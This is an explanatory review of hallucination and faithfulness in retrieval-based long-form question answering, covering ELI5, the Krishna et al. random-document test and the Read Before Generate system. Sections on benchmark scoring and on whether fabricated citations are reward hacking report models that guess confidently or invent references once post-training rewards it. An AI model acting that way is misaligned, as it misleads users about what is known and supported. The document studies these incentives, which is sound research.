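# Do AI systems make fewer unsupported claims when they read sources before answering? Faithfulness in retrieval-based long-form question answering

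## What long-form answers are and why they contain unsupported claims

Long-form question answering means answering a question with a paragraph or more of free text. Earlier question-answering systems returned a name, a number or a short phrase. Long-form answers now come from chatbots, search engines that write a summary above their results, and AI research assistants that compile reports. These answers often include claims that no document supports. A common remedy is to have the system search for documents first and use them to write its answer, but it is hard to establish how much this helps.

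A user of the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five asked how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. Jellyfish do have nerve cells, so a good answer has to correct the question. A *retriever* searches a large collection, such as Wikipedia or a crawl of the web, and returns pages that look relevant, perhaps because they share distinctive words with the question. A *reader* marks the passages that bear on the answer, such as a sentence on nerve cells but not one on stings. A *generator*, which is a language model, then writes the answer using the question and the retrieved text. The texts given to the generator are its *evidence documents*. Some systems have no separate reader and give the generator whole pages.

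The retriever can miss the page that holds the answer, and the reader can miss the right sentence. Even when both work, the generator can write something different from what they found, because it can also draw on what the language model learned from its training text. This knowledge is called *model memory*, or parametric knowledge, and an answer that comes from it alone is *closed-book*. The generator can still use model memory when it is given documents, so a paragraph can mix the two sources, and the wording may not show which one each sentence came from.

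The jellyfish question appears in *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), the first large dataset for the task, built from 272,000 of the forum's questions. Fan and colleagues paired each question with its highest-voted reply as the reference answer, 130 words long on average, and a support document of about 860 words assembled from passages in 100 web pages. When they checked 500 examples by hand, 65% of the support documents contained the complete answer and 92% contained something relevant. So for about a third of the questions, a generator that kept strictly to its document could not have answered in full. One of their generators also scored the same on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the human answers, with or without the support document (28.3). *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (2022) reports that ELI5 was still the only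 large public dataset for the task, and uses a version with Wikipedia as the source of evidence. Fan and colleagues had tried Wikipedia early on and found it too narrow for the forum's topics. A 2021 experiment found further flaws in ELI5 as a test of reading.

### Supported, faithful and factual

Suppose the retriever returns two passages on jellyfish. One, from an aquarium's website, states that jellyfish have no brain but have nerve cells that sense light and touch. The other, from a forum, wrongly states that most jellyfish live for a few hours. The generator writes an answer with four claims. A *claim* is one statement that someone can check on its own.

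| Claim in the answer | Do the two passages support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish have nerve cells that sense light and touch. | Yes | Yes |
| Most jellyfish live for only a few hours. | Yes | No |
| Their bodies are about 95% water. | No | Yes |
| Their nerve cells all sit in one cluster at the top of the bell. | No | No |

A claim is *supported* if it follows from a stated set of documents, and *factual* if it is true of the world. An answer is *faithful* if its evidence documents support every claim in it. The sample answer is not faithful. Cutting its last two claims would make it faithful, but half of the remaining claims would still be false. Changing the documents can also change whether a claim is supported without changing whether it is true. For example, adding a third passage on what jellyfish consist of would make the claim about water supported.

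Researchers define *hallucination* differently, so they would apply the word to different rows of this table. Some mean a plausible falsehood, which includes the claims about the lifespan and the cluster of nerve cells. Others mean a claim without support, which includes the claims about the water and the cluster. Both groups would report a hallucination rate of 50% for this answer, but only the claim about the cluster meets both definitions.

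### Likely text and rarely mentioned facts

In pretraining, a language model learns to assign high probability to each next word in a large collection of text. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. "Born on 3 July" and "born on 15 June" are equally good English, so a model with no information about the person will put some probability on both, and it will produce one of them when asked to write a biography.

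It is tempting to blame the errors in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model would make mistakes even if there were none. Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no test. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Build a test in which half the items come from true text and half are errors picked at random, and count the model as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|. Then

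error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration: the gap between the probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and the probability that true text puts on them.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the model can fail the test. First, it can accept an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as much. Second, it can reject a valid statement, which happens when it gives the statement a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is well calibrated, the statements at or below this threshold have about the same total probability under the model as in true text. The valid ones can account for only a little of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest is the probability of writing errors.

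The formula separates mistakes that more training removes from those that remain. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns it can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell it from the 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues also tie the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the number of things seen exactly once in a sample gives a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

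Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time, each giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The direction matches the theory, but the error rate rose only about half as fast as the share of facts seen once. Miscalibration also changes, so the count of rare facts alone doesn't give a real model's error rate. Miao and Kearns cut hallucination by up to 40% by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about things they had learned well.

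Full-sized models show the same dependence, which makes their knowledge uneven. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rose with the count. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that they would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little coverage. With retrieval, accuracy depended less on the count. This is the best argument for reading sources first, because the retriever may find a page containing a fact that appeared only once in training, or never.

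Rarity does not explain every hallucination. In a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that the theory predicts few errors about books and articles, because these are usually mentioned many times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are poor at storing a catalogue of titles. This may be right, but the count of rare facts did not predict it.

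### The many claims in a long answer

A short answer makes one claim and a long one makes dozens. Suppose that each claim is right with probability 0.98 and that the claims are independent. The chance that all of them are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself once per claim:

- 10 claims: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82
- 30 claims: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

A generator that gets 98% of its claims right makes at least one error in almost half of its 30-claim answers. For 95% of those answers to be free of errors, it would have to get about 99.8% of its claims right.

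Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Answers average 0.6 errors (30 × 0.02) whether or not the errors are independent, but the share of error-free answers depends on how the errors cluster. If errors always occurred together, 98% of answers would be error-free and 2% would be wrong throughout. If no answer had more than one error, only 40% would be error-free.

Errors could cluster because each one leads to the next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, using biographies that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote closed-book. An error made an error in the very next claim slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable effect on later claims. In the example above, that correlation raises the share of error-free answers from 55% to about 58%. When they planted a mistake in the first sentence and let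 the model continue, the rest of the biography was as accurate as before (91.2% of claims correct, against 90.8%).

Errors also cluster by topic, because models remember more about some subjects than others. If all claims were correct for half of the questions and 96% were correct for the other half, the average would still be 98%, and about 65% of 30-claim answers would have no errors. Zhao and colleagues' correlation does not measure this effect, because it compares each answer only with its own average.

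The fixed 0.98 is also unrealistic. When Zhao and colleagues asked for longer biographies, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Their automatic checker disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of claims, which is more than the error rate it was measuring, so the decline is more certain than the exact percentages. They traced the decline to the model running out of facts it had learned well. Accuracy dropped further when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, while the amount of preceding text made no difference. A request for 500 words on an obscure person pushes the model towards the facts that its training covered least.

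### Scoring that rewards a guess

A model that has not learned a fact could write "I don't know" or leave the doubtful sentence out, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers rarely reward either choice. After pretraining, developers shape the model's behaviour in post-training and judge the results largely by benchmarks, which are standard tests with published rankings. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and abstaining has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, is the closest to long-form answering, because it uses a language model to grade free-text replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, a reply that fails to help, which could include "I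 don't know", may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, shows the effect by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The *Nature* article repeated the comparison and added a run with instructions for the models to make their best guess.

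| Model and run | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 figures | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 rerun | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| o4-mini, 2026 rerun | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first in both ordinary runs, though it is wrong about three times as often. The proposed fix is to state a penalty in the question: one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model with confidence p that answers scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering has a better expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 75%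 sure.

The *Nature* article also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. When the models were not told how answers would be scored, the safeguard reduced errors on all four. It also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected it.

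Preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that human raters like, may also encourage unsupported claims. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has to produce a next word whatever the question. They argue that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern of words is and carry no information about what the model knows, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their own experiments, in which a separate program checked each claim against a structured set of facts and blocked any that failed, and no false answer got through.

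The SimpleQA figures are evidence against the strong form of this claim. When GPT-5-mini could abstain, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, of which only about 6 were right. It had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, which should not happen if nothing inside the model tracks what it knows. The two papers disagree less about outside checks than they suggest. Kalai and colleagues themselves observe that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know".

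Kalai and colleagues show that tests favour guessing, but not that models guess because of those tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined whether rewards cause models to invent references, using 900 questions and twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. However, Naboulsi had predicted in advance that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The other results could be explained by models simply following the request for citations. Naboulsi judges the reward explanation "possibly, but not proven", which seems right, though whatever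 the cause, asking a model for sources is very different from providing them.

Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues extend their analysis to models that search, because a search cannot find the answer to some questions, and on those questions guessing still scores higher than abstaining. Retrieved documents can fill gaps in what a model remembers, but they do not shorten the answer or change what graders reward.

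### The question, stated precisely

The cleanest way to test whether reading first reduces unsupported claims is to run one model twice on the same questions, first without documents and then with them. If a researcher instead compares a new system that searches with an older one that does not, other differences between the systems could also affect the result. A researcher can also give the model irrelevant documents in place of the relevant ones. If the answers are just as good, the content of the relevant documents was not improving them.

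The test also needs a stated set of documents to check claims against. A closed-book answer has no evidence documents, so it cannot be faithful or unfaithful to them. A researcher can check both the closed-book answer and the retrieval-based answer against a third body of text, such as Wikipedia or the open web. Checking both against the retrieved pages favors the retrieval-based answer, because a true claim from the model's memory counts as unsupported if those pages don't mention it.

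An answer can contain fewer errors just because it says less. If each claim has a 98% chance of being correct, cutting an answer from 30 claims to 10 raises the chance that it is free of error from 55% to 82%, even if the model reads no sources. Copying two sentences from a passage gives a completely faithful answer, but it may leave out most of what the person wanted to know. Evaluations therefore need to measure, for the same model on the same questions, both how much documents lower the share of claims that a stated set of texts fails to support and how much useful content the answer loses.

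## The 2021 experiment that replaced the retrieved documents with random ones

In early 2021, a system built by researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst led the public ranking for ELI5. It retrieved passages from Wikipedia and wrote its answers from the question and those passages. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, people liked the answers about as much as before. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes the system and the test, and tries to explain how a system could lead the ranking without using what it retrieved.

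### How the system found passages and wrote answers

The usual way to train a retriever is with questions paired with the pages that answer them. ELI5 has no such pairs for training, so Krishna and colleagues used the forum's answers as stand-ins for documents. Their encoder, a small neural network, turns a text into a vector of 128 numbers. They trained it to place each question's vector near that of its own answer and away from those of other answers, by minimising

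loss = −Σᵢ log [ exp(qᵢ · aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · aⱼ) ]

Here qᵢ and aᵢ are the vectors for question i and its answer, and j runs over every answer in the batch, the group of examples that the encoder processes together. The dot product qᵢ · aⱼ is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. The fraction is the probability that the encoder gives to the right answer when choosing from the batch, and a fraction of 1 adds nothing to the loss. If a question's dot product is 4 with its own answer, and 2 and 1 with the other two answers in the batch, the fraction is 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4 + 2.7) = 0.84, which adds 0.17 to the loss.

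Larger batches make the choice harder because more of the wrong answers are about nearly the same topic as the right one. The retriever's top result was a correct page for 6.8% of the validation questions, which were held back from training, with batches of 512 and 13.3% with batches of 12,288. To answer a new question, the system compares the question's vector with those of Wikipedia paragraphs and takes the seven closest.

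The generator had 486 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Krishna and colleagues pretrained it on about 28,000 books published before 1919, to encourage long and coherent writing. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on ELI5. Each example contained seven retrieved paragraphs, the question and a human answer, and the generator learned to predict the words of the answer.

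The ranking came from *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that ties eleven datasets to one copy of Wikipedia. Annotators marked pages that could help to answer ELI5's test questions. A system's combined score was its ROUGE-L, another word-overlap measure, but a question scored zero if the system's top page was unmarked. The new system scored 2.4 and the previous leader 1.9. Both scores are low because the top page was unmarked for about nine questions in ten. The combined score also had a loophole, because a team could do well by pairing a good retriever with a generator that did not use the retrieved documents.

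### The swap

Krishna and colleagues changed only the paragraphs that the trained system received when answering. (Roy's 2021 Google blog post, *Progress and Challenges in Long-Form Open-Domain Question Answering*, describes a generator fine-tuned with random documents, but the paper is clear that the swap came after training.) They ran the test with p set to 0.6 and 0.9. The generator draws each word from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to p, so answers are more varied at 0.9. Volunteers saw a question with one answer from each condition, in random order, and chose the one that answered it better.

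| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L with retrieved paragraphs | 24.42 | 22.62 |
| ROUGE-L with random paragraphs | 24.20 | 22.56 |
| Preferred the answer from retrieved paragraphs | 40% (78 ratings) | 31% (52) |
| Preferred the answer from random paragraphs | 33% (64) | 37% (63) |
| No preference | 27% (51) | 32% (54) |

Over both settings, volunteers preferred the answers generated with retrieved paragraphs in 130 ratings and those generated with random ones in 127. With so few ratings, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the volunteers could have missed a modest benefit from retrieval. They would probably not have missed a large one, because in a separate comparison they preferred human answers to the system's by 68% to 14%.

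The wording of the answers also suggests that the generator made little use of the retrieved documents. Krishna and colleagues measured the share of nouns and numbers in each answer that appeared in the retrieved paragraphs but not in the question. At p = 0.6, the share was 34.4% when the generator had those paragraphs and 31.7% when it had random ones instead. Most of the overlap therefore didn't come from reading the retrieved paragraphs. An answer about jellyfish, for example, will probably mention nerves and water, and so will an encyclopedia paragraph about them. The 2.7-point difference is weak evidence that the generator took something from its documents.

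The retriever often missed the right page, but even when it found one, the retrieved paragraphs did not score higher than random ones. For about 23% of the questions, at least one of the seven retrieved paragraphs came from a page that the annotators had marked. On those questions, ROUGE-L was 23.74 with the retrieved paragraphs and 23.91 with random ones.

The test measures general quality more than hallucination. Nobody checked the answers claim by claim, so there is no rate of unsupported claims for either condition. The volunteers sometimes judged which answer was more factually correct. At p = 0.9, they chose the answer generated with random paragraphs 29 times and the one generated with retrieved paragraphs 23 times, with 30 ties. At p = 0.6, they chose the retrieved version 10 times and the random version 2 times, with 9 ties, but Krishna and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions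 from so few ratings.

Other systems in the ranking had the same trouble. Petroni and colleagues had tested a language model called BART alone and then with DPR, a separate retriever. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with short answers, the retriever raised the share of exactly right answers from 21.75% to 41.27%. On ELI5 it lowered ROUGE-L from 20.55 to 17.41, and RAG, a system that trains retriever and generator together, scored 14.05. ELI5 was the only one of the benchmark's four question-answering datasets where retrieval made BART worse. A generator gains a great deal by copying short answers, because they often appear word for word in the right document, whereas forum explanations like those in ELI5 almost never do.

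### Why ROUGE-L could not measure the difference

Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced the measure in 2004 for scoring summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the system's text and a human reference, allowing gaps. Call its length L. Recall is L divided by the length of the reference, precision is L divided by the length of the system's text, and the score combines them:

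ROUGE-L = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If there are several references, the system gets its best score against any of them.

If the reference is "Jellyfish have no brain but have nerve cells", the false answer "Jellyfish have a brain but no nerve cells" scores 75 because six of its eight words match in order (jellyfish, have, brain, but, nerve, cells). The true answer "Neurons guide these animals; they lack a brain" scores 12.5 because only "brain" matches. Over a whole paragraph, common words such as "the" and "to" add matches regardless of the subject.

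Krishna and colleagues measured how far this goes by scoring texts that made no attempt to answer the question, along with human answers. These are results on the validation questions:

| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART with DPR | 18.5 |
| The question pasted five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system (p = 0.6) | 24.4 |
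| The two most similar human answers, compared with each other | 26.2 |

Pasting the question five times scores well because human answers reuse the question's words, and the repetition gives those words more chances to match in order. On the separate test set, this method scored 16.9, still higher than RAG (14.1) but slightly lower than BART with DPR (17.4).

The system also outscored the longest human answers, which the volunteers had strongly preferred. Their preference for the human answers was even stronger on factual correctness, at 76% to 2%. The human answers score low partly because people replying on Reddit can read the earlier replies and may try to add something different, which reduces the overlap. Length also affects the score. The system's answers averaged 187 tokens, or word pieces. When Krishna and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each answer, the score fell from 24.4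 to 17.4.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, reanalysed the human judgements that Krishna and colleagues had collected. In 419 comparisons of a human answer with a generated one, the answer that people preferred had the higher ROUGE score only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. When both answers came from models, the figure was 52%.

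The measure works better for some kinds of questions than others. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with human ratings of answers from seven language models. The correlation was 0.56 on factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, but −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, which are much closer to ELI5. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers with few words in common, so an answer's similarity to one person's wording is a poor guide to its quality.

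Because ROUGE-L gives a pasted question a higher score than RAG, it might not have detected the benefit of a good document even if there was one. The near-tie in ROUGE-L is therefore poor evidence on its own, and the argument from the random-document experiment depends on the volunteers' choices and the overlap in nouns and numbers.

### Why people found the answers hard to judge

The human evidence also has weaknesses. The 20 volunteers were mostly graduate students in computer science, but the questions covered history, politics, biology and many other subjects. The volunteers could look things up, but in interviews they told Krishna and colleagues that they often did not know enough to tell whether an answer was correct. Each pair of answers took about two minutes of concentrated reading. The hardest answers to judge were correct in one part and repetitive or self-contradictory in another,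 and the system often produced answers like this.

Expert judges help with some of this. Xu and colleagues hired people with degrees in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. These experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 written justifications, compared with 20 of 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project, although the two groups judged different questions. But the experts disagreed about which answer was better. Their agreement was 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some cared more about completeness and others about ease of reading. Experts also disagree when they judge newer models. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who ranked long research reports agreed with each other only about 55% of the time.

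Asking which answer is better is too broad a test to show whether documents reduce unsupported claims, because an answer can be judged better for its clarity even if it makes more such claims.

### Paraphrased questions in the training set

Even when given random paragraphs, the generator advised one questioner to protect electronics from solar flares with a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks electric fields. Its pretraining books all dated from before 1919, so the advice probably came from ELI5's own training set, where Krishna and colleagues found six questions on the same subject.

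To look for such overlap systematically, they used their retriever to find the seven training questions most similar to each of 300 validation questions, and three crowdworkers rated each pair. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, and all of them had a training question on a similar topic. When Fan and colleagues built ELI5, they had tried to prevent this by keeping any question that shared too many distinctive words with another out of the validation and test sets. That filter misses questions that ask the same thing in different words.

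The 81% is a rough figure. Agreement among the crowdworkers was only fair (0.29 on the same kind of scale). An automatic paraphrase detector flagged 46% of the same 300 questions, though it missed many paraphrases with different wording. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) used another automatic method to compare the questions and found considerable overlap, but less than Krishna and colleagues had. By then the makers of ELI5 had released a new version with most of the paraphrases removed.

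It is plausible that the generator had little need for the documents because it had already learned the answers in training, but the paper's results give this explanation only mixed support. If the system relied on memorised answers, it should have done clearly worse on questions without a paraphrase in the training data. ROUGE-L was 24.6 with a paraphrase and 24.2 without when the automatic detector sorted the questions, and 24.3 with and 24.8 without when crowdworkers did. ROUGE-L is a poor measure, so these figures don't refute the explanation either. A better test would have been to repeat the random-document swap on questions without a paraphrase and have people judge the answers, but the paper doesn't report one.

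### Answers that did not come from the documents

Krishna and colleagues' other explanation is that the generator learned to imitate answers that people on Reddit wrote from their own knowledge. The retriever attached Wikipedia paragraphs to those answers afterwards. The result is *source-reference divergence*, in which the text a model learns to write contains facts that its source lacks. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) gives an example from a dataset for turning tables into sentences. The human-written sentence includes "scrolling performer" and "fun game", neither of which is in the table.

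In ELI5 the mismatch was large. Only 28.8% of the nouns and numbers in the human answers appeared in the retrieved paragraphs and not in the question, compared with 15.1% for random paragraphs. If the paragraphs seldom help to predict the next word of a human answer, the generator learns to give them little weight. When the human answer includes a fact that the paragraphs lack, training pushes the generator to produce such facts without a source. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists this mismatch among the main causes of claims that go beyond the source. Mismatch cannot be the only cause, because *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites work in which models hallucinated even when their training examples had very little of it.

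Krishna and colleagues only suspected this mechanism. They did not train a second generator on answers that people had written from the documents, which would have tested it directly. Later research on other models makes it more credible:

- *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three datasets that developers use to train models to follow instructions. Few of the examples required the model to use text that the user had supplied. Marking those examples with a special signal in training, and then adding the signal to a prompt, made models use supplied text more.
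- *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that models rely more on memory after fine-tuning on many questions whose answers they already know. This would connect the paraphrased questions to the ignored documents, because a generator that meets the same question repeatedly in training soon knows the answer.
- *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the amount of relevant text that Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, received during fine-tuning. With more of it, they later answered more accurately when they had supporting text. They generally did worse when they had no text or when the text contradicted the right answer.

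In all three cases, the training examples affected how much a model used its documents, so ignoring documents is not a fixed property of language models. Krishna and colleagues' result applies to a 486-million-parameter generator, fine-tuned on forum answers that people had written without its sources, and a retriever that usually missed the right page. A later model that receives documents in its prompt, without fine-tuning on ELI5, might behave quite differently. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) reports a different result for larger models given random documents.

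Krishna and colleagues recommended that anyone building a long-form system run the random-document test and report the result. Read Before Generate, the 2022 paper whose system scored evidence before writing, was one of the first to do so.

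## Read Before Generate, the 2022 system that scored evidence before writing

The random-document experiment left open whether a different design could make a generator use retrieved text. In *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, Dan Su, Xiaoguang Li and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei introduced RBG, a system with a reader between the retriever and the generator. The reader scores every retrieved sentence as possible evidence, and the generator can copy words from the sentences with high scores. RBG ranked first on ELI5, and people judged its answers more correct than the strongest competing system's. Su and colleagues also concluded that its answers were more faithful, but that is harder to establish from what they measured.

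### Retrieving documents and scoring their sentences

The retriever is a version of DPR and, like Krishna and colleagues' retriever, finds Wikipedia paragraphs by comparing vectors. Su and colleagues trained it on other tasks in the KILT benchmark, such as trivia questions and fact-checking, where the right pages are known, rather than on ELI5's answers. It was hardly better than the earlier retriever at ranking the pages that annotators marked for ELI5 (10.8% against 10.7%), so any improvement in the answers had to come from later steps.

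The reader began as SpanBERT, a language model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned on six reading-comprehension datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. These datasets train a model to find a short answer inside a passage. For each word in a document, the reader gives one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there. A paragraph-length answer has no single start and end, so RBG adds these probabilities up over whole sentences. For sentence S in document i,

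Pⁱ_rea(S) = ½ × Σ [ Pⁱ_start(w) + Pⁱ_end(w) ], summed over the words w in S

Suppose an aquarium's page contains two sentences, "Nerve cells sense touch" and "Jellyfish drift". If the reader assigns 80% of the start probability and all of the end probability to the first sentence, that sentence scores (0.8 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.9 and the other scores 0.1.

RBG then normalises the scores across all the documents to give P_rea(S), though the paper doesn't specify how. The simplest way is to divide by the total, but the scores within each document already add up to 1, so every document would get the same share and the scores would only reflect how sentences compare within a document. With ten documents, an irrelevant one would get a tenth of the evidence score, as much as the best one.

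Nobody had marked the evidence sentences in ELI5 or in the second dataset, MS MARCO, which pairs questions typed into Bing with answers from crowdworkers. Su and colleagues therefore trained the reader together with the generator. Training raises a sentence's score when a higher score would have made the words of the human answer more probable. This favours sentences that share words with the human answer, and those sentences often, but not always, support it.

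The joint training mattered. When Su and colleagues kept the reader fixed after training it on its six datasets, ROUGE-L on MS MARCO was 24.51, lower than with no reader (24.66). Su's thesis, *Generative Long-form Question Answering* (2022), describes an earlier summariser that took its relevance scores from a fixed question-answering model. On one of its test sets, it did worse than the same generator without them (39.2 against 40.4 on ROUGE-1). Su suspected that the relevance scores were inaccurate and suggested training the two models together.

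### Encoding each document separately

The generator is BART, which has an encoder that turns the input text into vectors and a decoder that uses those vectors to write the answer one word at a time. The encoder relates every word of its input to every other word, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length. Ten documents of 300 words, joined into one text, would give it 3,000² = 9 million pairs to process.

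Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, avoided this with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). The encoder processes each document separately, together with the question, which takes 10 × 300² = 900,000 pairs (ignoring the question's own words). Doubling the number of documents therefore doubles the encoder's work instead of quadrupling it. The decoder then attends to the vectors from all ten documents together, so it can combine facts from several of them.

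Izacard and Grave tested FiD on questions with short answers. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised the share of exactly right answers by 3.5 percentage points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA. RBG uses the same design but gained nothing from extra documents. Su and colleagues tried four settings on MS MARCO, and 10 documents gave the best ROUGE-L (24.72) while 50 gave the worst (23.43). If every document does get an equal share of the evidence score, adding more should hurt, because the later ones are usually worse and each takes its share from the better ones.

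### Copying or generating each word

At each position in the answer, RBG combines two sets of probabilities:

P(w) = p_gen × P_gen(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_rea(w)

- P(w) is the probability that the next word is w.
- P_gen(w) is the probability that BART's decoder gives to w. The decoder has attended to the documents, but it can also draw on model memory.
- P_rea(w) is the evidence score of w, which depends on the sentences that contain it.
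- p_gen is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. At 1 the system only generates, and at 0 it only copies.

The system computes a new p_gen for each word as sigmoid(W_c h_c + W_g h_dec). h_dec is the decoder's vector at the current position, and h_c is an average of the encoder's vectors that gives more weight to those most similar to h_dec. W_c and W_g are weights learned in training, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

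To get P_rea(w), the paper adds up P_rea(S) over every occurrence of w in the documents. The result is not yet a probability distribution, because each word receives the whole score of its sentence. A four-word sentence with a score of 0.45 contributes 1.8 to the total. Dividing by the total over all words fixes this:

P_rea(w) = Σ n(w, S) × P_rea(S) / Σ |S| × P_rea(S)

Both sums run over all the sentences, n(w, S) is the number of times w appears in S, and |S| is the number of words in S. Here is the calculation for two very short documents, with each score divided by the total to normalise it.

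| Document | Sentence | Score within its document | Score across both, P_rea(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nerve cells sense touch | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1 | Jellyfish drift | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Jellyfish sting prey | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Most live briefly | 0.4 | 0.20 |

"Nerve" appears once, so its raw score is 0.45. "Jellyfish" appears twice, for a raw score of 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. The total over all words is 4 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 3.4, so P_rea is 0.45 / 3.4 = 0.13 for "nerve" and 0.35 / 3.4 = 0.10 for "jellyfish".

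Suppose the answer so far is "Jellyfish sense touch with their", and the decoder gives a probability of 0.30 to "brains" and 0.10 to "nerve". "Brains" appears in neither document, so its evidence score is 0.

| | p_gen = 0.6 | p_gen = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(nerve) | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.11 | 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.13 |
| P(brains) | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 |

The model picks the supported word only if p_gen is below about 0.4. The result also depends on normalising the scores. With the raw scores and p_gen at 0.6, "nerve" would get 0.24 and rank above "brains", but the probabilities of all the words would add up to 1.96 instead of 1.

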